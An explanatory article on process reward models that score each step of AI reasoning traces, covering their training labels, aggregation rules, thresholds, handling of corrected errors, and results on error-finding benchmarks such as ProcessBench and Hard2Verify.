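# Using trained process scorers to judge the quality of AI reasoning traces

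## What is a process scorer, and how does it come to judge reasoning?

Large language models usually write out intermediate work before they answer a hard question. This work is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A process scorer is a second model that reads the trace and gives each step a number, normally between 0 and 1, for how likely the step is to be correct. Researchers call it a process reward model, or PRM, because the number can serve as a reward when training another model. They now also use process scorers to measure how good a piece of written reasoning is.

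Take a small problem. A teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 12 pencils and splits the rest evenly between 2 classes. How many pencils does each class get? Suppose a model writes:

1. Four boxes of 12 make 48 pencils.
2. After giving away 12, the teacher has 48 − 12 = 38 left.
3. Each class gets 38 ÷ 2 = 19.

The right answer is 18. Step 1 is correct, step 2 gets the subtraction wrong, and step 3 divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. A step label is a mark given to one of these steps, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. It can come from a person, another model or an automatic procedure. The boundaries between steps are a convention. Many systems split the text at blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that the resulting steps vary in size with the format each model has learned.

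### Training on step labels

The most common type is the discriminative scorer, which returns only numbers. Its builders start from an existing language model, often one already good at mathematics. The model's last layer, called its head, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced that head with two small layers that output a single number, and trained the model on the number it gives at the last token of each step. At that point the model has processed the question and every step so far, but nothing later.

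Training then pushes the scores towards the labels. Write $s_t$ for the score of step $t$ and $z_t$ for its label. For one trace, the usual quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write in this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\left[z_t\log s_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-s_t)\right]$$

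Here $T'$ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if none is wrong. In the pencil trace, $T'$ is 2. A scorer that scores step 1 at 0.95 and step 2 at 0.30 has a loss of about 0.20. If it scores step 2 at 0.90, the loss rises to about 1.18, because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Training computes this loss over many thousands of traces and adjusts the scorer's weights to lower the average.

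Step 3 is left out of the sum because Zhang and colleagues dropped every step after the first error, on the ground that the validity of those steps no longer matters and might confuse the model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a more practical reason: people then only need to find the first mistake, which reduces the labelling work. As a result, the scorer doesn't learn how to grade steps that follow an error, but it still gives those steps a score when someone uses it. Lee and colleagues describe the underlying assumption, that every step after a wrong one is also wrong, as common in the field. It suits short school solutions better than the long traces of reasoning models, in which the model often goes back and corrects an error.

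Lightman and colleagues trained the model to predict a one-token label after each step, without adding a new head. For labels that are fractions, Zhang and colleagues trained with the squared difference between score and label. To compare whole solutions, a user still has to combine the step scores into one number, such as their minimum or product.

### Three other kinds of judge

A generative scorer writes a check of the trace before it gives a verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one called ThinkPRM, described in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They used an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to verify solutions whose steps already had human labels. They kept a written check only if it was in the right format, was not too long and agreed with the human label on every step. A thousand such checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, were enough to train ThinkPRM with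 ordinary next-token prediction. In a sample check of a geometry solution, ThinkPRM recomputes a surface area, rechecks whether cutting a cube out of a corner changes it by visualizing the solid another way, and marks the step correct. The score comes from the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct" or "yes" in its verdict, and users can average it over several independent checks.

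A person can read such a check and see where it went wrong, which a score of 0.30 alone wouldn't show. But the filter tests only the verdicts, so a check that reaches the right verdict by a bad argument passes. Khalifa and colleagues concede that some such checks may remain in their data.

An outcome scorer, or outcome reward model, is trained only on whether each trace's final answer was right. The pencil trace gets a single 0, which doesn't show that the error is in the subtraction. If the model had made a second error and written 38 ÷ 2 = 18, the trace would have gotten a 1, because the two errors cancel. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a known flaw in the labels. Outcome labels are easy to collect because a program can check the answers and nobody has to read the work. Outcome scorers also come in discriminative and generative versions.

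The last kind, a prompted judge, is a general language model with grading instructions and needs no special training. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses the open model GPT-OSS-120b to rate mathematical traces for logic and brevity, and instructs it not to solve the problem itself. When Khalifa and colleagues tried open reasoning models from around the start of 2025 as judges, some solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution they were given, and others looped until they ran out of space. Changing a few words of the instructions could move a judge's score on an error-finding test by three or four points. Judges have become much stronger since, but anyone who reports a prompted judge's grades still needs to report the prompt.

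### From picking answers to grading reasoning

The first process scorers were used to select solutions and guide training, not to measure the quality of reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a model learns better from feedback on its steps or on its answers, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning that the step was false or had to be undone to reach the right solution. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The scorers chose among 96 sampled solutions per problem and, in other runs, guided training. In the simplest comparison, 14.1 per cent of final answers were wrong when the process scorer chose the solution and 14.8 per cent when the outcome scorer did, so the step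 labels improved accuracy only slightly. To find out how often a right answer rested on bad reasoning, the team used human annotators again rather than the scorer.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Their human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. This time the process scorer clearly beat the outcome scorer, and the solutions it picked were right on 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems. Because labelling is expensive, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. As a result, only about 14 per cent of the labelled solutions end correctly, although about 73 per cent of the individual steps are correct. PRM800K therefore gives a scorer few examples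 of flawed work that arrives at the right answer, which is the case a judge of reasoning most needs to catch.

Human labels on this scale were too expensive for most groups, so researchers automated the labelling. The main method is the rollout label, in which a model finishes the solution several times from a given step and a program counts how many completions reach the known correct answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions. Under their "hard" label, a step is correct if any of the eight succeeds, and their "soft" label is the fraction that succeed. This method needs an answer key but no annotators. Later groups asked a strong language model to label the steps, and *ScalePRM* (2025) removes the need for an answer key by pooling several independent model checks of each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to newer work that takes labels from formal verification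 tools.

Process scorers are still used for their original purposes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these by stage. Scorers guide a trained model's search for an answer, filter or label data, and supply rewards during training. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), a model that writes software tests explores several lines of reasoning at once, and a process scorer keeps the best three at each step.

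The shift towards using process scorers for measurement is clearest in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), by Xia, Li and colleagues. They observed that earlier work had used the scorers to raise accuracy and had left their ability to locate errors largely unexplored. They trained models on PRM800K to classify each step as positive, neutral or negative, then calculated two scores from the class probabilities. A step's validity is the probability that it is positive or neutral, and its redundancy is the probability that it is neutral. They called the method ReasonEval and used it in two ways that have since become common.

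Xia and colleagues used ReasonEval to compare models and to filter training data. Among language models specialised in mathematics, they found that higher final-answer accuracy did not guarantee better reasoning steps on hard problems. They also report that training a model on solutions selected by ReasonEval helped it solve problems more efficiently and with better working.

A third use is scoring traces on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, to study the traces themselves. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer that Zhang's team released, over traces from 12 reasoning models and averaged the step scores. For part of the analysis they kept only the 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, on which the models do not differ in accuracy. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) similarly plots the scores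 that the larger 72B version of the same scorer gives to 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Flash Thinking.

Scores need to be more consistent for measurement than for selection. Picking the best of eight answers to one problem only requires the best answer to get the highest score. Filtering data at a cut-off of 0.8, or ranking two models with different writing habits, requires a score of 0.8 to mean roughly the same thing across problems and writers. The loss function does not guarantee this for material unlike the training data.

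Instruments for "reasoning quality" may not all measure the same thing. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded traces from nine open models with a prompted judge, which also saw the correct answer, and compared its grades with those of a process scorer. The correlation was only 0.15 over all traces, but rose to 0.78 when they kept only the traces in which each model was most confident. They take this as evidence that their confidence filter matters more than the choice of grader, but it remains unclear what either grader was measuring on the other traces.

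### What "good reasoning" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Lee and Hockenmaier found the field's terms so unsettled that they proposed their own scheme. When judging a scorer, it helps to distinguish five meanings.

**Each step is true.** "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pencils" is true of the problem, and "38 left" is not.

**Each step follows from what precedes it.** Step 3 of the pencil trace meets this criterion because, if 38 pencils remain, each class does get 19. Whether a step follows is a separate question from whether it is true.

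**The step makes progress.** "48 is an even number" would be true and follow, but it wouldn't bring the answer any closer. Lee and Hockenmaier call this criterion "utility" and find that the literature interprets it in two ways, either as the step being on the path of a known solution or as the step raising the chance of reaching the right answer.

**A reader can follow the trace.** If a trace says "next, add 42" without explaining where 42 came from, the reader is lost even if the sum is correct. How much explanation a trace needs depends on the reader. Roytburg and colleagues test how easy a trace is to follow by giving part of it to a weaker model and seeing whether that model can finish the task.

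**The text reflects how the answer was reached.** Researchers call this faithfulness, though many papers use the same word for a different property, consistency with the question. Reasoning is unfaithful in the first sense if the model guesses 18 from the look of the problem and then writes tidy arithmetic to support it.

Step labels mostly record the first two, in mixtures that depend on who wrote the rules. PRM800K's labelling instructions call a step neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also makes progress. But the paper's main text describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, including ones that are "subtly misleading". Xia's redundancy score depends on the first definition. In practice, the distinction between neutral and positive often disappears. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive,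 which removes progress from the score. As this would suggest, *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes standard scorers as often favouring steps that are valid but unnecessary.

Rollout labels, by contrast, record the chance of eventual success. Zhang and colleagues argue that a scorer trained on them therefore partly predicts the outcome, since a good model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter notion of validity, labeling each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. Step 3 of the pencil trace shows how these rules differ.

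| Labelling rule | What the label records | Step 3, "38 ÷ 2 = 19" |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | No major mistake so far | Wrong, because step 2 was |
| PRM800K, main phase | Correct, checkable, makes progress | No label; marking stopped at step 2 |
| Hard rollout label, as in Zhang and colleagues | Some completion reaches 18 | Dropped if step 2 came out wrong; otherwise correct only if a completion repairs the sum |
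| *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* | Valid given the earlier steps | Correct, on a literal reading |

The labels used to train process scorers reflect readability only indirectly, when the criteria require a step to be easy to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), whose labels cover subjects beyond mathematics, goes furthest. Its rubric marks a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even when the step is correct. This still doesn't test whether a reader can follow the whole trace, and Roytburg and colleagues found almost no link between process scores and their own measure of legibility.

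None of these labels measures faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. The annotator, the labelling model and the rollout procedure all rely only on the text, and a model that guessed its answer can still write a justification in which every line of arithmetic is correct.

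## How do step scores become a verdict on a whole trace?

An aggregation rule combines the step scores into one score for the whole trace. To accept or reject the trace, a user also needs a threshold, the score above which a trace counts as sound.

Both choices can change the result. Suppose a scorer gives the five steps of a trace 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.92. Write $s_t$ for the score of step $t$ and $T$ for the number of steps. With a threshold of 0.5, the usual rules give:

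| Rule | Formula | Trace score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | 0.40 | Flawed |
| Product | $\prod_t s_t$ | 0.31 | Flawed |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t s_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.79 | Sound |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 0.83 | Sound |
| Last step | $s_T$ | 0.92 | Sound |

The minimum depends only on the worst step, so one doubtful step and five equally doubtful steps get the same score. Every doubt lowers the product, even a trivial one, so a trace of 35 steps, each scored 0.98, falls just below 0.5. Under either mean, good steps make up for a bad one. Nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average 0.9. The last score leaves out the earlier scores, although the scorer has read the earlier steps before producing it.

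### What the step scores have to mean

The right rule depends on the question that each score answers. If a score is the chance that this step is correct, the minimum and the product both make sense. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give the argument for the minimum: a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is, so it is as good as its worst step. The argument for the product comes from the chain rule of probability, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use to design a scorer:

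$$\Pr(\text{all steps correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{step } t \text{ correct}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ correct})$$

The product is therefore a true probability only when each score is the probability that its step is correct, given that all earlier steps are. In the example, the 0.90 for step 4 would have to mean that step 4 is 90 per cent likely to be correct if step 3 is. Training that stops at the first error pushes scores towards this conditional probability, because every step the scorer learns from has only correct steps before it. *Linking Process to Outcome* also puts the product itself into the training loss. When answers to different questions were pooled and ranked by score, its scorer placed right answers nearer the top than the comparison scorers did, which is what a fixed threshold needs.

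A scorer trained on rollout labels instead estimates how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from the current step. If that chance is 80 per cent after each of five steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.33, because it counts the same doubt five times, but the real chance is still 0.80. Taking the minimum uses the score from the step where the prospects looked worst, even if a later step improved them. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team argue that the last score is the natural choice, since it already takes the whole solution into account.

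They tested this with best-of-N selection, sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one that the scorer rates highest. For several scorers trained on rollout labels, using the last score led to clearly better answers than using the minimum or product. For scorers trained on labels from people or from a language model, using the last score led to worse answers than either alternative. Two earlier papers had reported parts of this pattern. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked poorly for scorers trained on human labels and much better for those trained on rollout labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last score beat the minimum and the product for a scorer trained on soft rollout labels.

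Using only the last score makes a process scorer less useful for grading reasoning. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* points out that this turns it into something like an outcome scorer, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it departs from the scorer's original purpose. A high last score from such a model predicts that the answer is right, but a trace with a bad argument can also receive one.

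### How much the choice of rule matters

Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the rules. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, and had five language models write the traces. The figures below are the percentages of questions answered correctly when a discriminative process scorer picked one of 16 traces.

| Model that wrote the traces | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
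|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 60.3 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.3 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.9 |

The best rule beats the worst by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Switching to a generative outcome scorer gained more, between 2 and 5 points over the best of these rules. The result fits the Qwen team's account, because a language model labelled the steps in this training data and either the minimum or the product scores highest in every row. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the rule "significantly influences performance", but its comparison includes the maximum, which did badly, as expected, because it uses only the best step's score. The mean did slightly better than the minimum in that comparison, but the paper kept the minimum on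 the weakest-link principle.

Two rules can get similar results in a selection test and still disagree about reasoning, because the test only checks whether the chosen trace has the right answer, and many traces can share the same answer. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean on identical step scores from a Qwen scorer, with 32 traces for each question. On 500 competition problems, the two rules picked different traces 216 times but got 372 and 369 answers right. On 500 grade-school problems, they picked different traces 121 times and both got 447 right. Many of these disagreements may not matter. When people compared traces on which the product and another rule had disagreed, most raters had no preference in 374 of 420 cases.

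Zheng mainly studied what happens when a step is missing. If the other scores stay fixed, deleting any step with a score below 1 raises the product, whether or not the argument needed that step. In the example, deleting step 4 raises the product from 0.31 to 0.34, while the geometric mean falls from 0.79 to 0.77 because step 4 was better than average. In practice, the scorer rescores the shortened trace and may give the steps around the gap lower scores. Zheng inserted traces with a deleted step into the pools for seven scorers and two benchmarks, and counted how often the selected trace changed. The selection changed more often under the product in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen scorer, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance. Even so, the product favours short traces, so it can mislead a user who ranks traces of very different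 lengths.

The choice of rule matters more when the task is to recognise bad reasoning. In tests of their ReasonEval scorer, Xia and colleagues found that the minimum did much better than both means for validity. For redundancy, the two means did slightly better than the maximum. They suggest that averaging helps because their redundancy estimates are noisier. Averaging may also suit redundancy because a single redundant step does little harm, unlike a single invalid step, which can ruin an argument.

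### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is natural for a scorer trained on yes-or-no labels, but many scorers produce numbers on other scales. In *ProcessBench*, a collection of solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to convert the raw scores of two scorers from the company Skywork. They chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept it for harder problems. Jia and colleagues tuned their thresholds on competition problems and got values between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the training method and the underlying model. With a threshold of 0.2, the example trace passes under every rule in the first table.

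A threshold that works on easy problems may not work on hard ones. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 7B Skywork scorer accepted 82.9 per cent of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but only 31.9 per cent of those to olympiad problems. The olympiad solutions average 8.7 steps, compared with 5.1 for the grade-school ones, and length alone makes false alarms more likely.

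### Why long traces fail more often

Under the minimum rule, one false alarm is enough to condemn a sound trace. If the scorer wrongly flags a correct step with probability $a$, and its mistakes are independent, it condemns a sound trace of $T$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-a)^T$$

If a single flagged step is enough to reject a trace and false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent per step rejects about 18 per cent of sound 10-step traces and about 64 per cent of sound 50-step traces. Keeping the figure for 50 steps down to 5 per cent would require a rate of about 0.1 per cent per step. Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a scorer that wrongly flags one step in an unusual proof will probably wrongly flag the next. When false alarms cluster, they reject fewer sound traces than independent ones would at the same rate per step.

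The same formula gives a rough check on the Skywork figures. The scorer accepted 82.9 per cent of sound solutions at 5.1 steps, which implies a false alarm rate of about 3.6 per cent per step. At that rate, it should accept about 73 per cent of sound solutions at 8.7 steps, but it accepted only 31.9 per cent. Length therefore explains only a small part of the fall. The scorer must also have had a higher false alarm rate on the harder material, about 12 per cent per step if the mistakes were independent.

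Lee and colleagues turned the argument about length into a set of theorems. Let $u_t$ be the true chance that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the scorer's estimate. They multiply the estimates to get the trace score, so the errors add up on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log\hat u_t-\log u_t\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

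Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and $\rho$ limits how far nearby errors can cancel. As long as $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$, the expected squared error grows at least linearly with length. For instance, if each step adds an independent error of about 0.1 to the logarithm of the product, the product is typically off by a factor of 1.4 after 10 steps and 2 after 50. The lower limit is higher for generative process scorers, because sampling a written check adds noise at each step. Under the theorem, the error for outcome scorers stays below a limit that does not depend on length.

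The result for process scorers is a standard fact about sums of noisy terms, and it is convincing given its assumptions. The contrast with outcome scorers is weaker because Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of an outcome scorer's error never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the trace, which is most of what the theorem concludes. A model that reads 100 steps before giving one score could also become less reliable as traces get longer. The theorems also concern the product of step scores, whereas the main experiments use the minimum for discriminative process scorers. Finally, the theorems assume that a correct last step implies that every earlier step was correct, which excludes any trace that recovers from a mistake.

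The experiments give the theorems some support. Lee and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro traces into eight groups by length, from one or two steps to 14 or more, and measured how well each scorer distinguished right answers from wrong ones using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. As traces got longer, the F1 scores of both kinds of process scorer fell considerably relative to those of the outcome scorers. The last group pools traces of 14 to 162 steps, so it shows little about how the decline continues in the very long traces of reasoning models.

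They also correlated the average number of steps in each subject with the accuracy that each scorer added over a simple majority vote. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative process scorer, close to zero (−0.058) for the discriminative process scorer, 0.316 for the discriminative outcome scorer and 0.399 for the generative outcome scorer. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the generative process scorer's does.

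Training data, rather than compounding errors, might explain the generative process scorer's results. Lee and colleagues filtered the scorer's written checks against the step labels, as ThinkPRM's builders did, and long traces failed more often. Only 28 per cent of the checks survived, compared with 51 per cent for the generative outcome scorer, so the process scorer trained mostly on short traces. A looser filter kept 45.5 per cent and brought the trace lengths closer to those in the test, but accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 64.8 per cent. The missing long traces are therefore probably not the whole explanation either.

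### Errors that the model later corrects

The minimum rule treats any wrong step as fatal, even if the model later takes it back and finishes with a sound argument. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases in ProcessBench by taking every trace with a wrong step and a right final answer, which gave them 521 of 3,400 traces (15.3 per cent). Process scorers did particularly badly at recognising that these answers were right, and the 7B versions did worse than the 1.5B ones, while outcome scorers improved with size. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger process scorers had more thoroughly learned the assumption in their training data that nothing after an error can be correct.

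Whether this counts as failure depends on what the scorer is for. It does for Lee and colleagues, who ask only whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues used the same 521 traces to test whether scorers catch wrong steps behind a right answer, so they count a rejection as a success.

It also matters how these traces reached the right answer. Some may contain a real correction. Others may contain two errors that cancel, as they could in the pencil example, or a faulty step that never affects the answer. The ProcessBench annotators counted missing justifications and unwarranted assumptions as errors, so a solution that correctly guesses where a maximum lies, without justifying it, would count as having an error. Lee and colleagues do not separate these cases, but two facts suggest that real corrections are not the most common case. The solutions come from ordinary Qwen and Llama models,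 not from reasoning models that routinely recheck their work. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step also rises from 3.5 per cent on grade-school problems to 51.8 per cent on the hardest set, where unproved claims are hard to avoid. If the error was never corrected, a judge of reasoning should reject the trace.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested real corrections directly. They built two sets of traces with right answers, one without any errors and one in which the model made an error and then fixed it. These are the shares that three open scorers judged correct:

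| Scorer | No errors | Error, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Scorers mark down honest corrections, though by very different amounts. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to labels that stop at the first error. They propose labeling later steps as wrong if they build on the error ("error propagation") and as correct if they fix it or start a new, sound approach ("error cessation").

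Under these rules, the scores from the start of this section would reasonably describe a corrected trace, in which step 3 goes wrong, step 4 repairs the error and step 5 continues from there. Using the minimum, 0.40, would then give a low score to a trace that ends in a good argument, so the last score, 0.92, would be the better verdict. Yang and colleagues score whole traces by the last step. Under their labels, that score also means something different from a rollout forecast. If two errors cancel and the model never notices, the final step still depends on an error and should get a low score, even though the answer is right.

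Another solution, which Jia and colleagues suggest as a conceptual extension of their method, is to remove whatever the model has retracted and judge only the derivation that remains. In the example, removing step 3 gives a minimum of 0.90 and a product of 0.77. This keeps the weakest-link principle, but someone has to decide which steps the model has really retracted.

The wording of a trace is a poor guide to whether an error was corrected. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true correction from refusal to correct, where the model denies the error or leaves it in place, and from "fake correction", which it calls the most insidious kind. It finds that refusals and fake corrections replace true corrections as the dominant behaviour when reasoning models continue past their first solution. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what models write after reaching a first candidate answer, and its results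 challenge the belief that this reflection is the main way they correct themselves. Training on traces full of reflection made models more accurate, but it did so by improving their first attempts. A judge that accepts every "wait, that's wrong" as a repair would therefore pass traces that still contain the error. To credit corrections safely, it has to check that the new step fixes the mistake and that later steps no longer use the old result.

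## How well do trained scorers find the step that goes wrong?

A scorer's ability to pick solutions with right answers is only indirect evidence that it can find errors, so in December 2024 Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench to test error-finding directly. In this first-error task, a judge reads a mathematics problem and a written solution, then names the earliest wrong step or says that there is none.

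### How ProcessBench works

The benchmark has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 solutions to problems from each of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets are the hardest and include olympiad problems. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Their steps varied in size, so the team had a language model divide every solution again into steps of similar size.

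The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and dropped the solution if no three of the five gave the same verdict.

ProcessBench scores a judge on two accuracies. Accuracy on flawed traces, $a_f$, is the share for which the judge names exactly the right step. Accuracy on sound traces, $a_s$, is the share that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

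$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f+a_s}$$

The usual F1 score combines precision and recall instead, so the two are not comparable. As an example, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B scorer on PRM800K. On the GSM8K problems it found the right step in 53.1 per cent of flawed solutions and passed 95.3 per cent of sound ones:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 53.1\times 95.3}{53.1+95.3}=68.2$$

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean is lower because it penalizes a gap between the two accuracies, so a judge that passes every solution gets 0 instead of 50. The scorer judged 110 of the 207 flawed solutions and 184 of the 193 sound ones correctly. It either passed the other 97 flawed solutions or flagged the wrong step in them, and the score counts both failures the same way. The difference matters to someone who only wants to filter out bad traces, because flagging the wrong step still rejects the trace.

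### Trained scorers against prompted judges, 2024 to 2025

The table shows results for three prompted judges from Zheng and colleagues' December 2024 tests, two scorers from that period, and the two scorers that Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team released in January 2025. The two accuracies are plain averages over the four problem sets, and F1 is the average of the four F1 scores.

| Judge | Type | Flawed traces (%) | Sound traces (%) | F1 |
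|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained, 2024 | 20 | 79 | 31.5 |
| 7B scorer trained on PRM800K | Trained, 2024 | 42 | 90 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 54 | 73 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 69 | 74 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained, 2025 | 63 | 89 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained, 2025 | 71 | 87 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 82 | 95 | 87.9 |

In December 2024, most trained scorers did much worse than the best prompted judges. The five that other groups had released scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Their scores also dropped more on harder problems. Skywork's 7B scorer fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, whereas OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

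Much of that gap came from the size and quality of the underlying models. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a judge, it scored 19.9. After training on the step labels in PRM800K, the same 7B model scored 56.5, still below judges that were much larger or had been trained to reason at length.

A month later the Qwen team closed most of the gap with better labels. They computed rollout labels, asked a language model to check the same solutions, and kept only those where both methods placed the error at the same step. Their 7B scorer beat GPT-4o and every open model they had prompted, some of which were ten times its size. Both new scorers still trailed o1-mini on flawed and sound traces. The team also tested an outcome scorer on progressively longer portions of each solution, and it scored 38.9, higher than several of the older process scorers.

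### Scorers that write out their checks

In April 2025, Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM, a generative scorer, with a discriminative scorer built on the same model. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench, even though it was trained on 8,000 step labels and the discriminative scorer on about 712,000.

They also tested each model on the olympiad-level sets before and after training on the written checks. All four models improved, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points. The untrained models often gave no readable verdict, which earns no credit. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to give one, so the 70 points overstate how much the smallest model learned about mathematics.

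In *GenPRM*, first posted in April 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the scorer test its own argument with code. For each step, the scorer writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and reads the output before it decides. They also changed the rollout label, calling a step correct if the ratio of the success rate after it to the rate before it is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the success rate from 50 to 30 per cent has a ratio of 0.6, so it counts as wrong, although it would count as correct under the usual hard label.

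The 7B version of GenPRM, trained on 23,000 examples, outperformed Qwen's 72B scorer on ProcessBench, but only by checking each step several times and averaging the verdicts. The comparison is therefore between repeated checks by a small model and a single pass by a large one. The result is still useful for anyone who lacks the memory to run a 72B model but can wait longer for scores.

### Harder proofs and newer judges

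The solutions in ProcessBench come from 2024 models and mostly end in a short answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what strong models now write. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. Most of the problems are open-ended, so their solutions can't be judged by checking a short final answer. Annotators spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps and judged 42 per cent of them wrong. They counted any step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or rested on an earlier mistake.

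Qwen's 72B scorer fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same task in Pandit and colleagues' test, where the 7B version got 32.5 and a prompted GPT-5 got 69.7. Pandit and colleagues describe the Qwen scores as well below random guessing, but their baseline assumes that a guesser is right half the time on flawed proofs. With about nine steps to choose from, random guessing would find the wrong step far less often. On the simpler task of judging whether a proof contains any error, the 72B scorer averaged 66.8 per cent over sound and flawed proofs, where guessing would give 50. It therefore still had some skill, though much less than GPT-5, which reached 89.7.

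Weak judges failed in a consistent way: they passed nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench, dropped to 2.5.

Scores also depended on how the judges were asked. When Pandit and colleagues had judges label every step and then took the first error from those labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning helped the models they tried it on. Taking a majority vote over many quick checks from gpt-oss-20B barely helped, whereas GenPRM gained from repeated checking. The two experiments used different models, and one used much harder proofs, so it's unclear how general either finding is.

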